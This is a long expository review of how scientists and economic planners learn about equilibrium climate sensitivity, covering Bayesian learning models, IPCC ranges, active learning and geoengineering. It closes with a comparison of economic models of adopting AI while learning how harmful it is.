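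Disconcerting learning usually begins with evidence that is surprising but inconclusive, and it requires a distribution that is lopsided or has a heavy tail. The one-equation climate shows why. With Kelly and Tan's prior, one year of data at 1 °C of warming cuts the standard deviation of the feedback parameter b1 from 0.13 to 0.084, whatever the thermometer reads. The effect on ECS depends on which way the best estimate moves:

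| | Best estimate of b1 | 5th–95th percentile range for ECS | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 0.65 | 1.7 to 7.1 °C | 5.4 °C |
| After a surprisingly cool year | 0.55 | 1.6 to 3.1 °C | 1.5 °C |
| After a surprisingly hot year | 0.75 | 2.5 to 8.6 °C | 6.1 °C |

The planner knows b1 more precisely in both lower rows. After the hot year, however, her estimate is closer to one, where errors in b1 affect ECS most. If the next year's data leave her estimate at 0.75, the range narrows to about 4.2 °C, which is narrower than the range she started with. Hannart and colleagues expect the same sequence in climate science, with uncertainty falling once later evidence confirms the surprise.

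In one example, Cooke and Wielicki (2017), in *Merging Disparate lines of Evidence*, take a prior for ECS from US estimates of the social cost of carbon, with a mean of 3.29 °C and a standard deviation of 1.24 °C. An unexpectedly high result after ten years of simulated satellite observations raises the mean to 4.36 °C and the standard deviation to 1.57 °C. They call this negative learning, but in Hannart and colleagues' terms it is disconcerting learning, because the spread has grown and the example does not give the true ECS. They suggest that the wider spread seems strange only because scientists are used to bell curves, for which a new measurement can never increase the variance.

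New data still reduce uncertainty on average. Some observations would widen a Bayesian's beliefs, but if her variance is finite and her model is right, she cannot expect the variance to rise. In Cooke and Wielicki's simulations, the standard deviation falls from 1.24 °C to an average of 0.96 °C with today's measurements of global temperature.

This is a problem for any policy of waiting until the range has narrowed. In the one-year example, the government could decide immediately after a surprisingly cool year but would keep waiting after a surprisingly hot one. The policy therefore causes the longest delay when the evidence points to the most warming. The government would do better to watch its best estimate and the probability of very high values, both of which rise after the hot year.

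Hannart and colleagues argue in their closing discussion, which Curry (2013) quotes in her blog post *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, that the uncertainty in ECS is a poor measure of progress in climate science. On this view, the persistent width of the published range since 1979 does not prove that scientists have learned little.

### Growing confident in the wrong answer

In the experiments described so far, the observer has always used the right equations. In 2008 simulations by Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster, her model leaves out a process that she doesn't know about, which starts to strengthen the forcing once the planet has warmed by about 1 °C. This process, which could be, for example, an unknown interaction between aerosols and clouds, raises the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2 by 40%. The observer uses the incomplete model to update her beliefs about ECS every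 decade from 2000 to 2040.

When the true ECS is 1.5, 3 or 5 °C, her beliefs converge on values that are too high, because she sees more warming than her model predicts and can explain it within the model only by a higher ECS. She still underestimates future warming, because a higher ECS matches the effect of the missing process only for a while. After that, the missing process adds more warming than the higher ECS would.

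More data do not reliably correct the error. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the observer's forecasts, made in 2000, 2040 and 2080, of the temperature a hundred years later, and the later forecasts were worse. Her forecasts for 2150 did improve, but the later ones were easier because they looked less far ahead. Whether she has learned anything therefore depends partly on which forecasts are compared.

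They also calculated the cost of the mistake if society discovers it only in 2100. The observer underestimates future warming and so cuts emissions too little, at an expected loss of about $1.1 trillion in 1995 dollars. When the unknown process cools the planet instead, she cuts too much and loses only about $10 billion. The two processes differ in strength, so the comparison is inexact, but in this model cutting too little costs far more than cutting too much.

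Scientists studying the ozone layer seem to have had this experience. By the early 1980s, chemists had better measurements of the gas reactions that destroy ozone, and their models projected that emissions at the 1980 level would eventually destroy only 2 to 4% of it. These projections, industry opposition and fading public concern supported the wait-and-learn policy that many governments had adopted. But the models generally omitted reactions on the surfaces of particles, which scientists had assumed were too slow to matter. Then researchers discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, which those reactions helped to explain.

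The chemists had reduced the uncertainty about the reactions in their models, but this did not reveal the reactions they had left out. Bayes' rule has the same limitation. It divides probability among the possibilities in a model, so an observer whose model lacks the true explanation can end up with a narrow posterior around a false one. She can discover the mistake only by comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

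## Model predictions against the record since 1979

The learning models themselves can be compared in the same way with published estimates of ECS. The Charney report of 1979 proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C and gave no probability that the true value lay inside it. As Freeman (2025) recounts, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept that range in its reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001, raised the low end in 2007 and lowered it again in 2013. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues then reassessed all the evidence under the World Climate Research Programme in *An assessment of Earth’s climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (2020). The IPCC relied partly on their work when it narrowed its range in 2021.

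The last column below converts each range into values of f, the total feedback in Roe and Baker's formula ECS = 1.2/(1 − f).

| Estimate | ECS (°C) | Stated probability | Implied f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | none | 0.20–0.73 |
| IPCC fourth report, 2007 | 2.0–4.5 | at least 66% | 0.40–0.73 |
| IPCC fifth report, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | at least 66% | 0.20–0.73 |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–3.9 | 66% | 0.54–0.69 |
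| IPCC sixth report, 2021 | 2.5–4.0 | at least 66% | 0.52–0.70 |

The common remark that the range for ECS has hardly narrowed since 1979 was accurate until 2020 but is now out of date. Between the IPCC's fifth and sixth reports, that range halved and the range for f shrank by about two thirds, with nearly all of the change in f at the low end.

The upper end of the range for climate sensitivity is still uncertain. Sherwood and colleagues give a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C, which widens to 2.0–5.7 °C under their least favourable assumptions. They advise more caution about the 5–95% ranges than about the 66% range.

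### What the one-equation planner would have concluded

Suppose a planner had started in 1979 with Kelly and Tan's model and prior. Her central 66% range for ECS would have been 2.0 to 4.3 °C, not far from Charney's. Suppose also that her best guess of 2.76 °C was right and that warming rose steadily from 0.3 °C in 1979 to 1.0 °C in 2013, roughly as it did. By 2013, her 66% range would have been 2.6 to 3.0 °C, about a seventh as wide as the one the IPCC published that year. In about 1995, she would have rejected an ECS of 4.26 °C or more with 99% confidence, whereas Sherwood and colleagues could not rule out values above 4.5 °C in 2020.

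Kelly and Tan's starting point also seems inconsistent with their own equation. Their planner begins in 2005 with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the feedback parameter b1. If she had applied the same equation to the temperatures since 1979, the standard deviation would already have been below 0.04. The wide prior is realistic only because scientists had been unable to learn as quickly as the equation implies.

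This is strong evidence against the one-equation model as a forecast of how fast scientists learn from temperature, but weaker evidence about Bayesian learning in general. The experiments whose observers were also unsure about the ocean or the forcing would lead one to expect a record in which the low end of the range moves and the high end hardly does.

The published ranges are still an imperfect test, because they are the judgements of committees that weighed models and physical arguments along with the temperature record. Different authors also used different or vague definitions of ECS, which Sherwood and colleagues think produced some apparent disagreements that were not physical. Nobody observes the prior behind an IPCC range, but Ikefuji and Magnus (2020), in *The perception of climate sensitivity*, work backwards from the data and the posterior to recover it.

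### Why the warming record excludes low values more easily

The warming record does exclude low values of ECS fairly well. If N is the heat still flowing into the planet, mostly into the ocean, then the extra heat radiated to space for each degree of warming is

r = (F − N)/T

and ECS is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, about 4 watts per square metre, divided by r. Scientists call N the Earth's energy imbalance. Suppose, in round numbers, that greenhouse gases add 3.6 watts per square metre, that the planet has warmed by 1.2 °C and that the imbalance is 0.8. The answer then depends on how much cooling comes from aerosols:

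| Aerosol cooling (W/m²) | Net forcing (W/m²) | r | ECS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

In this example, ECS cannot be below 1.7 °C unless aerosols warm the planet on balance. It has no similar upper limit. From the second row down, each step adds 0.6 watts of cooling, but ECS rises by 0.7, then 1.3, then 4.0 °C. In 2025, Bauer and colleagues still judged that observations had done little to narrow the distribution of ECS.

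The second difficulty is that the planet does not warm evenly. How much extra heat it radiates depends on where the warming occurs, partly because clouds respond differently over different oceans (the "pattern effect"). If warming increases heat loss to space least in the regions that warm last, r will fall over time, and an ECS calculated from past warming will be too low. The correction again matters most when ECS is high. Lowering r by 0.3 in the table raises ECS from 2.0 °C to 2.4 °C, or from 4.0 °C to 5.7 °C.

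Sherwood and colleagues therefore estimate a separate sensitivity from the historical record and adjust it for the pattern effect. They note that, contrary to older assumptions, climate models show that twentieth-century warming could have been fairly weak even with a high ECS. Simple energy-budget calculations like the one above can be biased for this reason.

Measurements of the energy imbalance help, but they don't remove the ambiguity about forcing. In the row with 1.0 watt of aerosol cooling, ECS rises from 2.7 to 3.4 °C if the imbalance is 1.2 watts instead of 0.8 and forcing is unchanged. But cleaner air could also have produced the larger imbalance. If aerosol cooling has fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 watts, net forcing is 3.0 watts and ECS is still 2.7 °C. Anyone who infers a higher ECS from a growing imbalance therefore has to show that forcing has not grown by a similar amount.

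The cleaner-air explanation is also compatible with a high ECS. If a modest reduction in pollution has such a large effect on the imbalance, aerosols probably masked a lot of warming in earlier decades, which implies a high ECS. Scientists need better estimates of aerosol forcing to tell whether ECS is moderate or high. A longer temperature series will help mainly if aerosol cooling changes while greenhouse forcing keeps rising, so that the two no longer move together.

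### Clouds and ice ages

Most of the narrowing in 2020 came from combining the warming record with two other kinds of evidence.

One line of evidence is the study of individual feedbacks. Researchers use satellite observations and detailed models to estimate how each type of cloud, such as low cloud over tropical oceans, responds to warming. They then add the cloud feedbacks to those from water vapour, ice and snow. Earlier assessments mostly used this knowledge indirectly, through the spread of ECS among climate models or through expert opinion. According to Sherwood and colleagues, understanding of these processes has improved enough to support substantial conclusions on its own.

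Sherwood and colleagues attribute their narrower range of ECS partly to greater confidence in the feedbacks. This supports Hannart and colleagues, who argued against Roe and Baker that better knowledge of the feedbacks would narrow the range.

The other evidence comes from the climate of the distant past. Sherwood and colleagues consider the cooling at the height of the last ice age to be strong evidence against an ECS above 4.5 °C. The ice age is useful because it lasted long enough for the ocean to come close to equilibrium, so the ocean's heat uptake has little effect on the estimate. The two planets in the earlier example, with an ECS of 2.5 and 5 °C, had both warmed by 1.0 °C. If ice sheets and lower CO2 reduced the forcing on both by 8 watts per square metre, the first would be 5 °C colder and the second 10 °C colder once their oceans had settled. Fossil and chemical traces don't have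 to be very precise to show a difference of that size.

Such evidence has its own problems, because scientists have to estimate both the ancient temperature and the ancient forcing, and feedbacks may differ in strength in a colder world. Sherwood and colleagues correct for this possible difference in feedbacks and for the slow approach to equilibrium. They also examine two past warm periods, which have partly different sources of error.

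The more independent the errors are, the more combining the evidence narrows the range. Averaging three equally precise estimates of r reduces the standard deviation by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 18% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Sherwood and colleagues judged their three lines of evidence to be largely independent, and also tested the effect of dropping one entirely. But they used climate models to help interpret all three, and they warn that mistakes in those models could reinforce one another. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, also caution that simple rules for merging evidence easily mislead, so they use Bayesian networks, which record how each quantity depends on the others.

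The narrower range also applies to a slightly different quantity. Sherwood and colleagues estimate an effective sensitivity by extrapolating from the first 150 years after a hypothetical sudden quadrupling of CO2 to the point where the energy imbalance would reach zero, assuming that the average feedbacks of those years persist. Effective sensitivity is close to ECS and more relevant to the next century, but the two will differ if the feedbacks change later.

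The learning models therefore contain two errors that work in opposite directions. Their planner learns too fast from temperature because she knows too much about the climate's equations. She also ignores the fossils, satellites and cloud studies from which scientists have learned most in recent years, and this slows her learning too much. The errors may not cancel, but if they did, a model could predict the right date despite both.

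A modeller could add the missing evidence by hand, as the master's thesis *Optimal Policy Under Uncertain Climate Sensitivity in an Agent-Based Model* does. Its policymakers use Bayes' rule to learn from rising temperatures, and they also receive new probability distributions from outside the model, which stand in for progress in climate science. This is a more realistic account of where knowledge comes from, but the modeller has to decide in advance how fast science will progress. The model can therefore be used to study how policy responds to learning at that speed, but not to predict the speed.

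### Several times slower, or about a decade

Two groups of economists have tried to make the planner's learning more realistic and have reached very different forecasts.

In *General Bayesian Learning in Dynamic Stochastic Models*, Rudik, Lemoine and Rosenthal (2018) fit the planner's updating rule to the history of climate science. They conclude that a policymaker today must set emissions without expecting new information to arrive in time to revise policy. An abstract in the January 2018 programme of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists probably describes the same project. It predicts learning "several times slower than suggested by previous work" and attributes the artificially fast learning in earlier models to convenient statistical assumptions.

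The most important of these assumptions is the shape of the prior. Lemoine and Rudik explain that most models assume the unknown parameter and the weather noise are both normally distributed, and that the parameter enters the temperature equation linearly. This makes the prior conjugate, so the planner grows more certain at a predictable rate, regardless of the data. With other priors, the variance depends on the data and can grow as well as shrink.

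The history of the IPCC ranges gives some support to the more general method. Between 2007 and 2013, the width of the range for f grew from 0.33 to 0.53. A conjugate planner's range for ECS can widen after a hot year, but her range for f can only shrink, so her model rules out the widening that seems to have happened. This single episode is weak evidence, however, because a new group of authors might simply have been more cautious.

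Rudik and colleagues fitted their model in 2018, when the IPCC range was as wide as Charney's. Two years later, Sherwood and colleagues published a range less than half as wide. A rate of learning based on the earlier history would probably not have predicted this, and anyone who repeated the exercise now would expect faster progress from research as a whole. The forecast of slow learning holds up better as a claim about temperature data. The 2018 abstract supports that reading, since it concludes that policy may be less able to respond to new observations of CO2 and temperature.

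The faster forecast comes from the integrated assessment model in *Deep uncertainty quantification* (2021), which Aleksandra Friedl, Felix Kübler, Simon Scheidegger and Takafumi Usui presented at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2024. They use deep learning to solve the planner's problem, which lets them explore many combinations of assumptions on a laptop. Deep learning speeds up the calculation but doesn't affect how quickly the planner learns. She still uses the same conjugate form of Bayes' rule as in Kelly and Tan's model.

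In their draft of November 2023, which they mark as preliminary, they write that uncertainty about ECS resolves in about a decade. An abstract for a seminar at the Tinbergen Institute (2024) repeats the claim. The detailed results are less optimistic. They give the average number of years to partial learning, by the same test as Kelly and Tan's:

| True ECS (°C) | Years at 99% confidence | Years at 99.9% confidence |
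|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 3.42 | 16.4 | 24.2 |
| 4.5 | 27.3 | 38.6 |

Only the planner on the least sensitive planet finishes learning within a decade. That case is odd, because the draft gives two different lower limits for f. Under the limit in its table of parameters, the prior excludes any ECS below about 2.2 °C, including the true value for that planet, so the planner could never learn it.

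In the same model, each year adds about 15.5·T² to the precision of the planner's estimate of f, where T is the warming so far. If warming starts at 1.1 °C in 2015 and rises by 0.2 °C a decade, and the true ECS is about 3.4 °C, the planner would need about 17 years to reject the tail with 99% confidence, close to the 16 years in the simulation. Full learning, which means estimating ECS to within 5%, would take about 110 years.

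Three assumptions explain most of the remaining gap between this forecast and that of Rudik and colleagues.

The number of unknowns probably matters most. Friedl and colleagues leave only f uncertain. Their ocean is more realistic than Kelly and Tan's, since the deep layer takes about a century to close half of the temperature gap with the surface, but their planner knows exactly how slow it is and also knows the forcing. Lemoine and Rudik write that real knowledge has grown slowly partly because there are several unknowns, including ECS, ocean heat and aerosol forcing, which may be correlated. They also mention gaps in the observations and the complexity and coarseness of climate models.

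The second assumption, about noise, is that the weather shocks in the draft have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and are independent from year to year. If half of each shock carried over to the next year, the hand calculation would give about 37 years instead of 17.

The third assumption is the conjugate prior. It may make little difference with one unknown and well-behaved noise. It matters more when the learner could be wrong about the forcing, because surprising data should then make her less sure.

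The slower of the two forecasts is the better guide to learning from temperature. A model like that of Friedl and colleagues would also have predicted rapid learning before 2013, but the published range did not narrow in that period. Their result still suggests that temperature data could rule out the worst values within a few decades if other research had already settled the ocean's behaviour and the strength of aerosols.

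The difference matters for emissions policy. In the draft by Friedl and colleagues, a planner who can learn emits more than one who cannot, which makes the planet roughly 1 °C warmer in 2100 on average. They attribute the extra emissions to the value of a stronger signal, though some of the increase probably reflects a smaller need for insurance, as in Kelly and Tan's model. If learning is several times slower than the planner expects, she will have emitted the extra carbon and still be unable to reject high values of climate sensitivity.

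Economists disagree about whether expecting to learn raises or lowers the best carbon tax. In Lemoine and Rudik's version of Nordhaus's DICE model, the best tax in 2005 is $7.87 per tonne of CO2 if the planner expects to learn nothing and $8.52 if she expects to learn. They point out that the models differ in both structure and solution method, so nobody can be sure which difference explains the disagreement. They also warn that assuming overly rapid learning can reverse a model's conclusions about policy.

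## Paying to learn faster

The forecasts so far assume that the evidence is fixed at one global temperature a year, measured as well as today's instruments allow. But a government can buy better instruments, or change what it does to the climate and observe the response. Economists call this active learning.

### Buying better thermometers

*Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, by Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, gives the planner a research budget as well as an emissions policy. The figures below come from the 2016 draft. The journal version, Hwang, Hofkes and Tol (2018), reports effects in the same direction.

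Their planner does not know f, the total feedback, and learns it from global temperature. Two kinds of noise get in her way. The weather varies naturally, and her measurements contain errors because weather stations, ships and buoys cover the planet only patchily. The two variances add up:

noise variance = 0.08² + a/K

Here 0.08 °C is natural variability, K is the money invested in observation so far and a is $3.42 million. Doubling K halves the second term, but no amount of money reduces the first.

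Hwang and colleagues estimate that the instruments in use in 2005 cost about $500 million to install and $450 million a year to run. They add the two to get a starting K of $950 million, which corresponds to a measurement error of 0.06 °C and total noise of 0.10 °C.

The planner then spends about $340 billion in the first year and very little afterwards. That figure mostly reflects an assumption, because she stops spending once the measurement variance falls below a level that the modellers chose. A level ten times higher would cut the cost to $34 billion. Most of the benefit also comes from the first part of the spending. Under the formula, raising K tenfold to $9.5 billion removes 90% of the measurement variance, while raising it from $34 billion to $340 billion lowers the total noise variance by only about 1.4%.

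The case for spending more than $450 million a year is stronger than the case for any particular sum. In the earlier studies that Hwang and colleagues review, estimates of the value of knowing ECS range from about $7 billion, for learning it now instead of in fifty years, to $800 billion, if the world must stay below 2.5 °C of warming.

Perfect instruments would speed up learning only modestly. They would reduce the noise variance from 0.0100 to 0.0064, which would make each year of data 56% more informative. In the simulations, the time needed to halve the relative uncertainty about ECS (its standard deviation divided by its mean) falls from 51 years to 45. A planner needs a third less data but saves much less than a third of the time, partly because the planet keeps warming, which makes the last years of the period the most informative.

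Better instruments do more to rule out the worst cases. By 2105, they reduce her probability of an ECS above 4.5 °C from 5% to 2%, and of an ECS above 10 °C from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 125,000.

How fast the planner learns depends far more on the assumed speed of the climate's response than on any instruments she can buy. At 1 °C of warming, raising f from 0.60 to 0.65 changes this model's prediction of next year's temperature by only 0.0035 °C, while natural variability is more than twenty times as large. A year at 1 °C adds 0.49 to the precision of her estimate of f with the 2005 instruments and 0.76 with perfect ones. In the model by Friedl and colleagues, where the surface responds faster, it adds about 15.5.

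She might do better to buy other evidence. *Active Learning about Climate Change*, an earlier paper by Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, also lets her pay for observations from the past and for better theory, which are closer to the evidence that narrowed the ECS range in 2020. *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity* estimates the value of two observing systems, one for global temperature and one for the effect of clouds on the planet's energy balance. Cloud measurements have the advantage of bearing directly on the feedback scientists understand least.

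### What faster learning does to the carbon tax

Hwang and colleagues report the best 2015 carbon tax, in dollars per tonne of carbon, for four planners. They use Nordhaus's damage function and a steeper one from Weitzman.

| Planner | Nordhaus's damages | Weitzman's damages |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that ECS is 3 °C | 32.0 | 37.7 |
| Uncertain, will never learn | 39.0 | 201.2 |
| Uncertain, learns from existing instruments | 37.6 | 56.4 |
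| Uncertain, can also buy better instruments | 35.8 | 43.2 |

The option to buy instruments lowers the tax by 5% with Nordhaus's damages and by 23% with Weitzman's, so the planner cuts emissions less. Under Weitzman's damages, learning without the instruments has already removed most of the insurance against extreme warming.

These differences are probably too large. The first planner knows that ECS is 3 °C, while the others start from a best guess of 3.4 °C, so uncertainty does not explain the whole gap. The true ECS is also 3 °C in all the main simulations, and Hwang and colleagues warn that fixing it exaggerates the effects of learning. They also treat only one parameter as uncertain. Even if the differences are accurate, a 5% lower tax is a small adjustment to a policy that starts now, and it gives the planner no reason to wait.

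### A sceptic's reason to cut emissions

*Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2014) considers a decision-maker who accepts that the planet is warming but does not know whether people are the cause, which is a more basic doubt than uncertainty about the size of ECS. Van Wijnbergen and Willems argue that he should cut emissions, because the cut would help to reveal the cause. Politicians with this doubt usually argue for leaving emissions alone until the cause is clear.

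They write the warming in each period as

warming = α + β × emissions + noise

and allow two possibilities. Either emissions cause all the warming, so that α is zero, or a natural trend such as a brighter sun causes all of it, so that β is zero. At one level of emissions, α/β, both theories predict the same warming and the data cannot separate them. Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that the world is at that level now, since otherwise the sceptic would have less excuse for his doubt.

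Suppose the planet warms by 0.3 °C per period at today's emissions, and the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.12 and +0.12 °C. Under their rule, the sceptic learns the truth only if he observes a temperature that one of the theories rules out.

| Emissions, compared with today | Warming if emissions are the cause (°C) | Warming if the cause is natural (°C) | Chance of learning the cause |
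|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | 0.36 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.30 | 100% |

Raising emissions by a fifth is as informative as cutting them by a fifth. Van Wijnbergen and Willems prefer the cut because a sceptic who learns that carbon is harmless can burn the unused fuel later, whereas extra emissions cannot be taken back if carbon proves harmful.

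Their equations support the second half of this argument better than the first. As in the models of Kolstad and of Ulph and Ulph, bad news never makes the sceptic want emissions below zero. He prefers to cut emissions because the stock of fuel is finite. If he learns that carbon is harmless, he will want to burn all the fuel that remains, and each unit burned early leaves him less to burn then. Van Wijnbergen and Willems note that tipping points would strengthen the case for cutting emissions, but their model has none.

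They allow about 15 years for a slowdown in warming to stand out from the weather. The sceptic only has to see that slowdown, although global temperature might take as long as 1,000 years to fall significantly after emissions stopped. They use acid rain as a precedent. Norwegians once disputed whether people had made their lakes acidic, and the doubt largely disappeared after governments cut sulphur emissions and the acidity fell. That experiment was easier because sulphur leaves the air within days or weeks, while carbon dioxide stays for centuries.

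### When a cut strengthens the signal and when it weakens it

In Kelly and Kolstad's model, cutting emissions slows learning. In both that model and van Wijnbergen and Willems's, data are most informative when emissions are far from the level at which the competing theories make the same prediction. Kelly and Kolstad's planner knows that carbon warms the planet, but not by how much. Her theories make the same prediction when there is no extra carbon in the air, so a cut makes her data less informative. For the sceptic in van Wijnbergen and Willems's model, the theories make the same prediction at today's emissions, so any change makes his data more informative.

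The difference therefore depends on whether the learner knows what temperature would do without emissions. If she does, the information about β grows with the square of the level of emissions. If she doesn't, it grows with the square of their deviation from their own average, because steady emissions look just like a natural trend. Here is the information from ten periods, in arbitrary units, for two emissions paths:

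| Emissions path | Natural trend known | Natural trend unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in all ten periods | 100,000 | 0 |
| 100 in five periods, then 60 in five | 68,000 | 4,000 |

The same cut removes about a third of the first learner's information and provides all of the second learner's. Even after the cut, he knows much less than she does.

Van Wijnbergen and Willems leave out learning about the exact value of β because they think it can hardly be learned. Their argument is therefore about establishing that people cause warming, not about estimating ECS faster. For someone who already accepts that people cause warming, the older result applies. But a planner who can buy thermometers has little reason to keep emissions high to get data, since she can set emissions and her research budget separately.

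### Dimming the sun as an experiment

Solar geoengineering looks like a better experiment than an emissions cut, because reflective particles in the upper atmosphere cool the planet quickly. Kelly and colleagues let a planner use it while she is unsure about two things: the feedback parameter b1 and φ, the effectiveness of the particles. Once she has removed the influences she knows, the part of next year's temperature that she has to explain is

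b1·T − φ·F·g + noise

where T is current warming, F is the yearly push from greenhouse gases and g is the amount of geoengineering. One unit of g is about 5 million tonnes of sulphur.

As in Leach's model, errors about the two unknowns can offset each other. For a huge programme, with g at 7 and the model's starting values of 0.85 °C for T and 0.54 °C for F, the expression without noise equals about 0.20 °C whether b1 is 0.65 and φ is 0.092, or b1 is 0.70 and φ is 0.103. The second pair of values means stronger feedbacks and more effective particles, but the planner could not distinguish the two cases by measuring temperature. If the planner stopped the programme for a year, the two predictions would differ by 0.04 °C, less than half of a typical weather shock.

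Kelly and colleagues describe two ways in which geoengineering can slow learning. A small programme offsets part of the warming, so the remaining warming is harder to distinguish from random weather. Any programme also makes a hot year harder to interpret, because the cause could be strong feedbacks, a weak cooling effect from the particles, or chance. With their 2015 starting values, more geoengineering speeds learning about φ only if g is above 7.34, or about 37 million tonnes of sulphur. By their figures, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million. Speeding learning about b1 would require g above 114. The best policy sets g at 0.088 in the first year, and average g in their simulations never reaches 7.34.

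The threshold of 7.34 depends on Kelly and colleagues' assumption that the planner's initial errors about b1 and φ are linked, as if she had estimated both from a single 140-year record containing nine years with large eruptions. But they take the two estimates from separate sources, climate models and volcanic data. If the errors are unrelated, the threshold for φ starts at zero in their formula, so she would learn something about the particles from even a small programme, though it would still slow her learning about b1.

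Either way, modest deployment barely changes how much she learns, which is the main reason it is a poor experiment. With the best first-year programme and the linked errors, their formula gives variances of b1 and φ less than 0.1% higher than without geoengineering. In their simulations, her estimate of φ hardly improves even by 2200.

In this model, cutting emissions slightly speeds learning, because the particles have less forcing to act on and their uncertain effect is therefore smaller. At a g of 0.1, eliminating a year's emissions lowers the variances of b1 and φ by less than 0.01% in the following year. But over decades, the cuts would also hold down temperature, which would weaken the evidence about b1.

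Kelly and colleagues do not model laboratory work or local field tests. Either could measure how the particles behave without changing global temperature, so the planner would not have to separate the particles' effect from the planet's feedbacks.

### What the ocean delays

Thermometers reduce measurement error, and changes in policy can separate one cause from another. But neither makes the deep ocean warm sooner, and most of the difference between a moderate ECS and a high one appears only after the deep ocean has warmed.

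If a government permanently removed 1 watt per square metre of forcing, the surface would cool within a few decades by about 0.42 °C for an ECS of 3 °C and about 0.53 °C for an ECS of 5 °C. The eventual cooling would be about 0.8 and 1.3 °C. These figures use the fast and total responses calculated earlier and a forcing of 3.8 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2. An experiment lasting a few decades would therefore have to detect a difference of about 0.1 °C, and a small error in the estimate of the ocean's heat uptake could produce the same difference. Hwang and colleagues similarly think that policy experiments suit problems with a short lifetime, such as monetary policy, better than climate change or pensions.

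Measuring ocean heat partly avoids the delay, but only if scientists also know the forcing. Spending on ocean and aerosol measurements could therefore produce an estimate of ECS sooner than spending on better surface thermometers would.

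## Economic models in which society learns how harmful AI is

Economists have built models in which a planner decides how widely to use AI while learning how harmful it is, much as the climate planner learns the ECS. The main difference is that Kelly and Tan could calculate the speed of learning from climate data, whereas the economists who model AI have no comparable data and choose the speed themselves.

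Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that news about harm arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society learns about harm only by using AI. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study testing AI before release. The details below come from their revised preprint of May 2026.

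| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans | Guerreiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether a disaster will happen, and when | Whether AI does more harm than good | How much an algorithm harms its users and everyone else |
| What society observes | Whether the disaster has happened yet | A sign of harm, more likely the more people use AI | A test result, more likely the more people take part |
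| Who pays for the observation | Nobody, though waiting delays the benefits | Everyone harmed by early use | Everyone harmed by the test, including people outside it |
| Can society undo the harm? | Only in about half of the sectors using AI | Always in one version, never in the other | It can stop further harm by withdrawing the algorithm |

### News that arrives with time

Acemoglu and Lensman divide the economy into many sectors. Each can keep its old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. They assume a 20% chance of an eventual disaster, meaning that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses. Each sector using AI at that moment has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers damage of one to five times its output from then on.

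Before a disaster, the planner's position consists of her belief and the quality of the two technologies. Afterwards, it also includes the list of sectors that are stuck. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year, so each quiet year is mildly good news:

odds of a disaster after t quiet years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 0.05, which means that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to happen. They cite no data for the 20 years. The planner's probability of a disaster then falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years without one, and to 1% after 64. With λ at 0.10, it would reach 1% in 32 years. They base the initial 20% on a survey of AI experts, doubling the median estimate of existential risk, about 10%, to include lesser harms.

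A sector should switch to AI when

this year's gain from switching > chance of getting stuck this year × lifetime loss from being stuck.

At the start, the chance of getting stuck is 20% × 0.05 × 50%, or 0.5% a year. This chance falls as years pass without harm from AI, while the gain from AI grows, so the least harmful sectors switch to AI first and the most harmful last. The table applies the paper's formula to two growth rates for AI, with the old technology growing at 2%.

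| Quiet years | Probability of a disaster | Sectors using AI, if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption accelerates because the level of damage the planner will tolerate roughly doubles each time the probability of disaster halves, so each halving lets more sectors adopt AI than the one before. Learning causes much of this acceleration. If the planner's probability of disaster stayed at 20% and AI improved by 2.6% a year, the first sector would switch after about 37 years instead of 18, and the most harmful 30% of sectors would never switch.

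The faster-growing technology ends up spreading more slowly, which Acemoglu and Lensman call surprising. Damage grows with the quality of AI, so faster growth also increases the harm from being unable to stop using it. Delaying adoption loses little, because at a discount rate of 4% the distant benefits of a technology growing at 3.8% count almost as much as present ones.

In this model, a higher λ speeds up learning because each year without a disaster is more informative, but it also means that a disaster, if one is coming, will probably come sooner. These effects partly cancel. With AI improving by 2.6% a year, doubling λ shortens the time to full adoption from 43 years to 32, and halving it lengthens the time to 51. In the climate models, more precise temperature measurements speed up learning without increasing the danger.

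The choice of λ also determines how long regulation has to last. Private firms adopt AI too early because they ignore part of the damage, and a tax on use can correct this. The best tax falls towards zero in the long run only if λ is greater than AI's growth rate, as it is when λ is 0.05. If λ were 0.025 and AI improved by 3.8% a year, the tax would rise indefinitely.

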